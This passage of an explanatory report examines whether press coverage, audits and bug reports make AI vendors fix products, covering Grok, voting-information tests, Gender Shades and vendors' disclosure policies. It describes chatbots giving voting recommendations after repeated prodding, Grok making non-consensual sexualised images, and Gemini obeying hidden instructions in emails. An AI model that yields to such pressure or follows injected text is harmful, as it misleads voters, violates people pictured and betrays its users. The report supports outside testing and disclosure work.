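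By then several governments had intervened. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X urgently on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the 14th, the day of the second restriction.

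Reporting alone achieved little in the first week. The paid-only rule came seven days after the Reuters count, but only one day after the Commission's order and four days after Ofcom's approach. The second restriction followed the two national blocks and the British investigation. Part of it depended on each country's law, which makes sense as a response to lawmakers and regulators, since embarrassment alone would have given the company less reason to vary the rule by country.

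But regulators learned much of what they knew from the coverage. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" when it opened its investigation, and it could not have moved within days if it had needed to gather the evidence itself. The reporting was probably necessary for the restrictions, and the threat of fines and blocks probably determined how strict the restrictions were. In the ChatGPT case, by contrast, OpenAI backed down before any regulator had time to act.

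The restrictions were also incomplete. After X's second announcement, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. X had done more to keep such images out of Grok's public replies than to stop people from making them in private.

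### The 2026 voting test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) paid Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type. They asked about the candidates in 63 close races and the rules for voting.

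Gardner (2026) announced the project's interim results on 26 October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but its best-known figure comes from a smaller October sample, whose size the announcement does not give. In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained wrong or outdated information, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

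Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, the chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR, the US public radio network, covered the findings on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises its story. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, the interface developers use to connect a model to their own software, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

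Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a vendor can give its own app instructions and tools that a model lacks when a developer calls it directly, and most voters use the app. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, while IFPG had at least checked, using an internal comparison. Without that comparison's sample size and results, it is unclear how far it supports the one-in-three figure. For now, the figure is a fair reason for voters to check Claude's answers against an official site, but weaker evidence that Claude's app is worse than Copilot's.

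Microsoft told NPR that it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". Of the five cases, this one has the weakest evidence that the test changed the product. Microsoft did not say in the statement what it had changed or when, and the wording is broad enough to fit almost any criticism. Even if Microsoft was reacting to IFPG's report, it made the statement only a day before the election, after many people had voted and some registration deadlines had passed.

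NPR also ran a smaller test, posing as three New York voters with different politics and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but after two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to at least some of the voters. OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions in Claude's app to handle requests for voting advice better. Its statement was more specific than Microsoft's, but it concerned recommendations rather than wrong deadlines, and Anthropic did not say that either test had prompted the update.

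### Changes that vendors later reversed

| Product | Testers and size of test | Vendor's first change | Time from publication | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Roose, one two-hour conversation, plus other users' screenshots | Five turns per conversation | One day after Roose's column | Raised in stages to 30 turns by June 2023 |
| ChatGPT's shared conversations | Fast Company, nearly 4,500 conversations found by search | Option removed | One day | OpenAI described the experiment as over |
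| Kumma | PIRG, three toys fully tested | Sales suspended and OpenAI's service cut off | About a week | On sale again with another company's model |
| Grok's image editing | Reuters, 102 requests; AI Forensics, about 20,000 images | Paid users only, then a block on revealing edits | 7 and 12 days after the Reuters count | Grok still made such images for Reuters in late January |
| Copilot's voting answers | IFPG, seven products | Unspecified improvements | At most a week | Unknown |

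A reversal can help or harm users. Microsoft raised Bing's limits as it repaired the model, restoring the long conversations that most people had used without trouble. Meta similarly restored sharing in Muse after moving the exposed pages to new addresses. FoloToy's return is more worrying because the visible change was a new supplier.

Temporary measures suit vendors because they end bad coverage quickly and are easy to undo. Few reporters check the product again once the coverage ends. Reuters did test Grok a second time, and without that test the public would have had only X's word that the restrictions worked.

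Removing an option, as OpenAI did, is easier to verify than changing a model's behaviour. Users can see that the tick box has gone, but not whether Copilot now gives the right deadline in every state, and it may not keep doing so even if it does now.

### What small tests can and cannot show

Tests like these catch failures that ordinary users encounter, including some that the vendor's staff would not think to look for. For example, a security team may spend weeks attacking a toy's servers without asking the toy where to find matches. But most of the published tests were small, and the products gave different answers to the same question.

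In February 2023, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce other people's strange conversations with Bing by typing the same prompts, but found that it "never seems to work". He eventually got a similar reaction by asking about Marvin von Hagen, a user who had published the chatbot's hidden rules. Thompson wondered whether Microsoft was updating Bing while he tested it. Murray and colleagues likewise warn that the toys' answers varied and that their report presents "simply a sample".

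A small test can prove that a failure is possible, since one transcript is enough, but it provides little evidence of how common the failure is. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every hundred conversations on some topic, a tester who tries 20 conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing it. If users have a million such conversations a day, about 10,000 of them will include a dangerous answer.

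Retests can make a failure look fixed when it isn't. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten and the runs are independent, a tester has a 35% chance of getting ten clean runs in a row even if the vendor has fixed nothing. It takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. A reporter therefore learns very little by asking a chatbot the same question twice after an announced fix.

Larger tests measure error rates more precisely. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, collected 2,400 election answers in ten states, 400 from each model, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). With 400 independent answers, a researcher can measure an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points either way, which is enough to tell a good chatbot from a bad one but not to tell two good ones apart.

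However, tests aren't comparable just because they are large. In May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained a factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates of up to 48%. IFPG's figure for clear errors across all questions was 5.1%. This lower figure is not good evidence of progress, because the tests covered different products and questions, and the researchers may have set different standards for an error. Chatbots may still have improved between May and October. In August States United, a group that works on elections, called technically accurate answers "a key improvement".

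Results also depend on how testers ask. Roose kept his conversation going for two hours, and NPR pressed chatbots that had already refused. Vendors often object that hardly anyone behaves like this, and Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. The objection is stronger for voting advice than for toys, because a child may well talk to a teddy bear for an hour. It doesn't apply to Fast Company, which found what real users had already exposed.

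Coverage favours famous products and well-placed testers. Gupta's conversation came months before Roose's, but Microsoft imposed its cap after Roose's column appeared in the New York Times. Murray and colleagues fully tested three AI toys, while more than 1,500 companies were making them in China alone. A toy worse than Kumma may stay on sale because no reporter has heard of it.

Regular testing with a fixed set of questions would help with several of these problems, since researchers could compare products and check whether a fix had lasted. Researchers at MIT used a repeatable method to collect 16 million chatbot answers during the 2024 US election campaign. One of them, Chara Podimata, told the newsletter Tech Brew that such research should become "a staple of every election" in the United States.

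## Studies that measure whether public pressure changes vendors

OpenAI stopped letting search engines list ChatGPT conversations a day after Fast Company wrote about them, and few people would doubt that the article prompted the change. Most cases are less clear, and judging whether publicity made a difference requires a comparison with flaws or products that received no publicity. In the 2000s, economists compared software flaws that became public with flaws that stayed private. In 2018, two researchers compared facial analysis companies that had been named in an audit with companies that had not. Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison for AI assistants.

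### What a change is worth to the vendor

A vendor that considers only its own costs will change a product when

*pD* + *R* > *C*

- *p* is the probability that someone exploits the flaw if the vendor leaves it.
- *D* is what that would cost the vendor in compensation, fines and lost customers, so *pD* is the expected loss.
- *R* is the reputational cost of inaction: the trust and sales the vendor loses because people know it left the flaw alone, whether or not anyone exploits it.
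- *C* is the cost of the change, including engineers' time, delays and any features that users lose.

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant has a flaw with a 2% chance of causing an incident that would cost the vendor $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million. If only the vendor and the finder know about the flaw, ignoring it does $200,000 of damage to the vendor's reputation. If newspapers cover it, the damage is $5 million. The vendor therefore stands to lose $2.2 million by ignoring a private report and $7 million by ignoring a public one. A patch costs $500,000 at any time. A redesign costs $4 million before launch and $40 million afterwards, because by then customers rely on the features it would break.

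| Change | Cost | After a private report ($2.2 million at stake) | After publication ($7.2 million at stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch before launch | $0.5 million | Worth making | Worth making |
| Patch after launch | $0.5 million | Worth making | Worth making |
| Redesign before launch | $4 million | Not worth making | Worth making |
| Redesign after launch | $40 million | Not worth making | Not worth making |

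Publicity changes only one of these decisions, whether to redesign before launch, and only if a patch is inadequate. If a patch satisfied the critics and removed $6 million of the $7.2 million at stake, only $1.2 million would be left to justify a $4 million redesign, so the vendor would not do one.

The model predicts that vendors will make their big changes before launch and mostly patch afterwards. It also predicts that publicity will matter most for moderately expensive changes, since vendors make the cheap ones anyway and refuse the very expensive ones. Microsoft's rebuild of Recall before its release and the recurring leaks in Copilot both fit the pattern. But these cases don't test the model, because it is easy to fit a model to cases one already knows.

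If *R* also grows with each week of delay, a vendor with a long queue of flaws will fix the published ones sooner, even if it would have fixed all of them eventually.

*D* includes only the vendor's losses. If an assistant leaks someone's medical records, most of the harm falls on that person, so a vendor can save money by leaving a flaw unrepaired even when the harm to the public far exceeds the cost of the repair. Publicity helps by increasing the vendor's own losses. There is some evidence for this. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, cite a study by Telang and Wattal (2005) in which firms lost market value after flaws were disclosed. Publication can also raise *p* by alerting attackers to the flaw, which gives the vendor another reason to act but puts its users at greater risk.

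### How disclosure affected patching times

The economist Ashish Arora, with Rahul Telang and other colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether software vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combines records from CERT/CC, which usually gave vendors time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and SecurityFocus, a website where people often published flaws immediately. The data cover flaws from 2001 to 2003.

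Researchers usually analyse such data with survival models, which doctors also use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here a flaw "survives" until the vendor patches it. The models can include flaws that were still unpatched when the study ended; leaving these out would make vendors look faster than they were. They can also handle flaws that were first reported privately and became public before the patch.

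In a 2006 paper, Arora and colleagues estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reported a similar effect, with disclosure making a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The 2006 paper also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and that open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts at the companies and sent them a useful analysis. If so, a good coordinator can speed up a fix without publicity.

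These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustments. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses the team's data, shows that in the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. This is probably because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first. A fair comparison has to match public flaws with private ones of similar severity.

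After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer to arrive, or 63% longer in a revised model. But the statistical output in the post seems to show the opposite, so the post may not independently support the original finding. A positive coefficient in this kind of model normally means that the patch comes sooner, and the post's average coefficient for private reporting is positive. The coefficients for severity and open-source vendors are also positive, and reading them in the normal way matches the 2006 finding that patches came faster for more severe flaws and from open-source vendors. On that reading, private reporting of a flaw of average severity is associated with slower patches only in the 2003 data.

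The original papers are still the best evidence that disclosure speeds up patches. But their raw data and published model support opposite conclusions, and an outsider's attempt to reproduce the result is unclear. It is reasonable to believe that publicity made software vendors patch faster in the early 2000s, but a specific figure such as 29 days is much less reliable.

The number of days would not apply to AI assistants in any case. Vendors in 2001 had to prepare a patch that customers could install on many kinds of machine, while OpenAI can change ChatGPT on its own servers. Researchers also cannot make a new estimate from the recorded flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT, because the finders seem to have reported nearly all of them privately, leaving no group of immediately published flaws for comparison.

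### Whether publication helps attackers

To measure the risk from attackers, Arora and colleagues used honeypots, computers that researchers connect to the internet to attract attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any traffic to it is suspect. The team checked traffic to 14 honeypots for known signs of attacks on 328 flaws, chosen at random from the public catalogue, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The team found attempts to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

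In the simplest comparison, the team took the change in attacks on published but unpatched flaws from one period to the next and subtracted the change for flaws that were still secret. On average, publication appeared to add 0.74 attacks per machine per day for each flaw. This figure seems to contain a sign error, because attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats the fall as a rise. Correcting the sign reduces the average to about 0.25, and without one unusual pair of periods it would be slightly below zero.

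The team preferred a regression that removes lasting differences between flaws, such as some being easier to attack. It gives an increase of about 0.11 attacks a day. Publication probably attracted some attackers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because so few flaws were attacked.

Patches also gave information to attackers, who could compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor had repaired. When a vendor published a flaw together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Many users were slow to install patches, so attackers still had plenty of targets.

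*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* is a study of security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Immediate disclosure of a flaw made attacks start sooner and reach slightly more of the potential targets, but slightly reduced the total number of attacks. Defenders who know about a flaw can protect themselves against it, which may explain the reduction.

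Publication therefore has drawbacks, but the evidence doesn't show that they are large enough to justify keeping flaws secret indefinitely. An earlier theoretical paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, as summarised by Arora and colleagues, concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best and that a limited period before publication can push vendors to act in time. Arora and colleagues also cite Rescorla, who argued in 2004 that finding flaws improved software overall too little to outweigh the drawbacks of disclosing them. His argument applies best to products in which one patch does nothing to prevent the next flaw.

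Publishing details of a flaw in an AI assistant after the vendor has fixed it on its own servers is much safer than publishing a patch was in 2003, because users don't have to install anything. Meta's Mac app and MCP servers still carry the risk that users will update late.

### The Gender Shades audit and its retest

Patching studies compare flaws, so they cannot show whether naming a company makes it improve a product more than its rivals do. The best evidence on that comes from facial analysis products older than any current AI assistant. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three services that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female: IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The audit used photographs of members of parliament, balanced by sex and skin tone. All three services made far more mistakes with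 darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

The researchers followed a procedure close to coordinated disclosure. On 19 December 2017, they sent the companies a version of the paper that didn't name them. They named the companies publicly in February 2018, when the New York Times covered the work. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

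In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their figures, rounded here, are the overall error rate and the percentage-point gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error.

| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
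| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

Average overall error at the named companies fell 7.2 percentage points, from 9.4% to 2.2%. Amazon and Kairos averaged 7.6% in 2018, but nobody had run the test on them in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini say that no conclusion is possible about how fast the two companies improved. If their average had also started at 9.4%, it would have fallen by 1.8 points, about 5.5 points less than at the named companies.

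That starting point is a guess, but to have improved as much as the named companies, Amazon and Kairos would have needed an average error of 14.9% in 2017, worse than any company in the first audit. The gap between their error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men would have had to be about 49 points. Since neither company made any errors with lighter-skinned men in 2018, a gap that large would probably have meant getting darker-skinned women wrong about half the time, no better than chance. It is much more likely that the two companies improved less than the named companies.

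The repeat audit is stronger evidence than a case history because the researchers tested the products directly, using the same photographs both times, instead of relying on what the companies said. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, also help to rule out general progress as an explanation. If the whole industry had been getting better at recognising faces, their results should have been closer to the other companies' by August 2018.

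The comparison still has serious weaknesses. It covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which to name. They picked the original three partly for their market share, added Amazon because police were using its product, and added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Amazon was as large as IBM or Microsoft, so a lack of money doesn't explain its result, but the company may have had other priorities.

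The audit may also have influenced Kairos, a company it did not name. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Kairos released a new algorithm in October 2018 and that its chief executive said the research had inspired it. The retest took place two months earlier, so it missed the change. Such spillover makes an audit's effect look smaller than it is, because companies in the comparison group are also responding to the audit.

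Some of the improvement at the named companies may already have been under way. IBM said in February 2018 that it had been working on the problem for nine months, according to a statement quoted in Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks*. If so, it began at about the time of the first test and well before it heard from the researchers. The audit could still have led IBM to finish sooner or put more people on the work, but not all 7.7 points of IBM's improvement can be credited to it.

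The study also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of a private warning, because the three companies in the first audit got both and the other two got neither. The researchers think that naming several competitors together pressured each not to fall behind, which is plausible and would raise *R* in the model. But Microsoft might have made the same changes after a private email. Testing this would require warning every company privately and publicly naming only some.

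Finally, a company can improve on a test without improving much elsewhere. The researchers gave no company the photographs between the two tests, which makes deliberate cheating less likely, but companies knew which task and which groups the audit covered. After companies fixed the errors in the audit, the wider industry still had a problem. NIST later examined 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. For some algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African-American and Asian faces than for white ones.

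Gender Shades probably caused a good part of the improvement at the companies it tested, though nobody can say how much. The companies remained under pressure after releasing the new versions. In June 2020, after protests about racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales to the police. The protests are the more obvious cause of those decisions, but campaigners and politicians had been citing the audit for two years.

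### Repeat tests of AI assistants

The closest equivalent for AI assistants comes from public broadcasters. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. It then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a second round with 22 organisations in 18 countries. Journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025).

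The 14-point fall to 37% is probably a real improvement. The second round used 30 core questions, so the BBC's share was presumably about 120 answers, 30 from each assistant. With that sample size, the margin of error on the 37% is roughly nine percentage points either way, which is smaller than the fall. Across all the broadcasters, the figure was 45%, and for Gemini alone it was 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing.

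The improvement is much harder to credit to the BBC. The broadcasters collected the new answers in late May and early June, less than four months after the first study came out, and vendors were releasing better models throughout that time. Both rounds covered the same four assistants, with no unnamed product for comparison, so the results can't show how much improvement would have happened anyway. The broadcasters also wrote a new set of core questions and used the free versions of the assistants "this time", which suggests that the first round had used other versions. The newer models, the new questions and any change of version could each have changed the score even if no vendor had responded to the BBC's report.

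More retests may follow. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a chatbot benchmark and describes *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* as the first in a series of reports. Repeated tests would show whether assistants are improving, but no repeat audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared named assistants with similar unnamed ones, as the Gender Shades retest did.

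Copying that design would be difficult because a few companies supply most assistants, and researchers would want to name them in any audit worth publishing. Researchers could instead publish only some of their findings. If they found 200 questions that an assistant got wrong, they could publish a random 100, keep the others secret and retest all 200 some months later. If the assistant improved equally on both halves, the vendor had probably made a general improvement, perhaps one it had already planned. If it improved only on the published half, the vendor had responded to the publicity but fixed only the published examples. Users would not hear about half the errors in the meantime, so this method would suit errors about football results better than errors about medicines.

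### The missing denominator

Cases such as Recall and Muse cannot show how often outside scrutiny works. Calculating a success rate requires both the number of reports that led to a change and the total number made. Published histories include only some of the successful reports and give almost no information about the total.

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers have published 30 cases in which a vendor changed a product after their report. If they made 60 reports, the success rate is 50%. If they made 3,000, it is 1%. If vendors also quietly fixed the flaws in another 600 of those 3,000 reports, the rate rises to 21%. Leaving out ignored reports makes outside scrutiny look more effective than it is, and leaving out quiet fixes makes it look less effective. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

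Public records probably miss many reports that led to no change, and many fixes too. A researcher whose report is ignored may give up without publishing, or may have signed an agreement not to publish. Journalists have little reason to write about a vendor that did nothing unless the flaw is alarming. Some vendors also fix AI flaws that their reporting policies don't mention. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of those policies, counts 115 vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws, including Cursor, a maker of programming tools that has patched some. Even a complete list of fixes would overstate what outsiders achieved, because vendors such as OpenAI sometimes already know about a flaw when the report arrives.

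Studies of ordinary software have had a better record to work from. Arora and colleagues drew their 328 flaws at random from a catalogue and found that vendors had not patched 77 of them, or 23%. They could measure that rate because the catalogue included unpatched flaws as well as patched ones. It left out flaws that nobody published, but it gave the researchers a defined group to count.

Vendors of AI assistants could provide most of the missing figures by publishing how many outside reports they receive, reject and fix each year, and how long the fixes take. They would have to count harmful answers as well as security flaws, or the totals would leave out much of what journalists and consumer groups find. CERT/CC and the operators of shared forms such as FLARE-AI could keep an independent count by recording each report when it is sent, before the vendor responds.

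## Surveys of which flaws companies accept and what protects researchers

Vendors rarely publish how many outside reports they reject, but many publish rules about which reports they will accept. Three researchers at the University of Edinburgh collected those rules from 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, tracking changes up to August 2025. Company rules also affect the risks of testing itself, since a vendor can ban or sue people who break its terms of service.

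### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The Edinburgh team took its list of vendors from nine categories of AI product from the market research firm Gartner, counting each company once. The list ranges from model providers such as OpenAI to data science platforms. It leaves out businesses that only put someone else's chatbot on their website, and most small firms with modest AI products. A preliminary look suggested that such firms had not yet covered AI in their policies, so the survey probably makes the industry look better prepared than it is.

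For each vendor, the team searched the standard file where websites list security contacts, the main bug bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site. It found a way to report flaws at 168 vendors (64%) and none at 96 (36%), two of which may have shut down. Of all the vendors, 40% had bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave little more than an email address.

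The researchers then searched the 168 documents for AI terms and found that 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, explicitly mentioned AI flaws. They split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by what it covered. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which is high enough to make the categories reasonably trustworthy.

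Model providers did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel. Of the 33 bounties that published their rates, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

### What the 91% and the 50% measure

In the survey, 91% of "AI system" flaws were in scope and 50% of "AI feature" flaws were out of scope. These percentages are based on the 140 times a policy listed a type of AI flaw as in or out of scope, not on the number of vendors.

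| Kind of flaw | Examples | Listed as in scope | Listed as out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Reaching another customer's data, acting without permission | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| AI models | Prompt injection, copying a model, jailbreaking | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| AI features | Harmful answers, invented facts | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The 91% describes only how vendors treat system flaws when they list them. One vendor can account for several mentions, so the 29 favourable mentions come from at most 11% of the vendors in the sample. The other vendors haven't necessarily rejected such flaws, because a company that promises to fix any leak of customer data would presumably fix one that ran through its chatbot.

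Policies accepted prompt injection 10 times out of 14 and model extraction, which means copying a vendor's model by querying it, 9 times out of 10. They accepted jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its own safety rules, 3 times out of 11. Harmful or insecure answers were in scope 10 times out of 22, and invented facts 1 time out of 7. Vendors are most willing to hear about flaws that expose customers' data or the vendors' own property, as one would expect of companies that consider mainly their own losses.

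The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The mismatch is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the database relies on press coverage and public submissions, and an offensive answer is much easier to notice than a data leak that the vendor fixed quietly.

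### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Vendors in the survey fall into three profiles. Of these vendors, 46 (17%) count as proactive because they tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite reports of AI flaws and explain which ones qualify. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, only add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

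The 115 silent vendors (44%) take security reports but don't mention AI. Of these, 49 use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, where the submission form has categories for AI flaws. A researcher can therefore file a report about an AI flaw but can't tell beforehand whether the vendor will consider it.

The label "restrictive" is harsh for most of the 103 vendors (39%) given it. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports, including the travel site Tripadvisor, which excludes attacks on its AI systems, and the bank Nubank, which describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all. Many may be young companies that haven't set one up yet, and some would probably answer a clear email if the researcher could find the right address.

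The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53 that address AI, five more than the survey's headline figure of 48. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### How late the policies came

Tripadvisor's policy was also the first to mention AI, which it ruled out of scope in December 2018. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor listed the problem as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. About 70% of the policies' mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic papers.

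The researchers think vendors reacted much faster to flaws in language models. Part of their evidence is that the software company Asana listed prompt injection in 2020. That date is hard to believe, since Willison did not coin the term until September 2022, and the survey dates Asana's change to March in one passage and June in another. But the broader point holds without Asana, because several vendors began accepting AI reports in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

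The lag measures when companies changed their wording. The researchers acknowledge that a late policy doesn't prove that protection came late. A vendor may have accepted such reports for years under its general terms or found the flaws itself.

### Written policy and actual conduct

All of the survey's findings are limited because the team did not send vendors any reports to test how they would respond. The team also could not see the scope of ten private bounty programs, which are open only to invited researchers.

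Other cases suggest that companies' policies do not reliably predict their decisions. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the survey, yet it closed Hagenah's report about the rebuilt Recall without a fix. OpenAI's policy excludes most complaints about content from its bounty, but the company removed searchable conversations a day after a magazine wrote about them. Meta is in the most welcoming group, but its only known response to the Muse bounty report about virtual machines was a clearer warning.

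A policy probably matters most before anyone files a report, because finders can use it to learn whom to contact, whether they can expect payment and whether the company might sue them. The Edinburgh team recommends interviewing finders, which would show whether vendors follow their own rules. Reporting the same flaw to vendors with different policies would be a more direct test, but a genuine flaw shared by several products is hard to find.

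### Grounds for turning a report away

The team also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors said the flaws had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five said the flaws were hard to reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no way to patch them. When judging individual reports, vendors also object that an attacker must first trick the user, a reason the survey doesn't list separately.

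**Intended behaviour.** An assistant that reads email and acts on it will always be able to do things its owner might regret. A vendor that treated every such ability as a flaw could not offer the product, and its bug bounty would pay people for disagreeing with the design. The travel site Skyscanner excludes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".

Researchers can reply that the customer didn't write the design and may not know about it. Microsoft designed the first version of Recall to keep its record in a readable file, and still rebuilt it. A vendor has good reason not to pay a bounty for intended behaviour, but the design may still be unsafe, so a vendor that closes a report on this ground ought to pass it to the people who can change the design.

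**The user must be tricked first.** Someone who does whatever a stranger asks can lose their savings even when no AI is involved, and vendors can't fix that with a patch. Severity scores also rate a flaw as less serious when the attack depends on the user's actions, as Microsoft's score for SearchLeak did.

In September 2025 the security firm FireTail told Google that Gemini would act on text in invisible characters, including text that arrived in an email or a calendar invitation. According to FireTail, Google declined to act because it regarded the problem as social engineering, which means manipulating a person rather than a program. That reasoning has some merit if victims have to paste the hidden text into Gemini themselves, but it is much weaker when the text comes by email, because the user only has to ask for a summary and cannot spot the trick. Three months earlier, Google had thanked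 Nassi and his colleagues for showing how an attacker could manipulate Gemini through a calendar invitation.

**Content rather than security.** OpenAI argues in its policy that model safety problems don't suit a bounty because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A security engineer can close a leak in an afternoon but can't retrain a model, and a chatbot can produce so many wrong answers that a company couldn't keep paying for each one. Google gives a similar reason, in words that the survey uses as its title, and runs a separate programme for reporting abuse.

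The harm to users doesn't depend on which department handles it, though. A child who learns from a toy where to find matches is in more danger than most people whose chat history leaks. Vendors can also act on content when the press covers it, as Microsoft did when it capped Bing's conversations. The best answer to OpenAI is that a vendor can accept a report without paying for it. OpenAI's argument is a reason not to offer a bounty for every bad answer, but it isn't a reason to deny the finder an address and a reply. The Edinburgh researchers take roughly this position. They ask vendors to collect reports about content and follow the trends, but not to include content in their bounties.

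### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited many of the techniques that safety researchers need, such as getting past a model's safeguards. A company could close the account of a researcher who used these techniques without permission, or sue the researcher.

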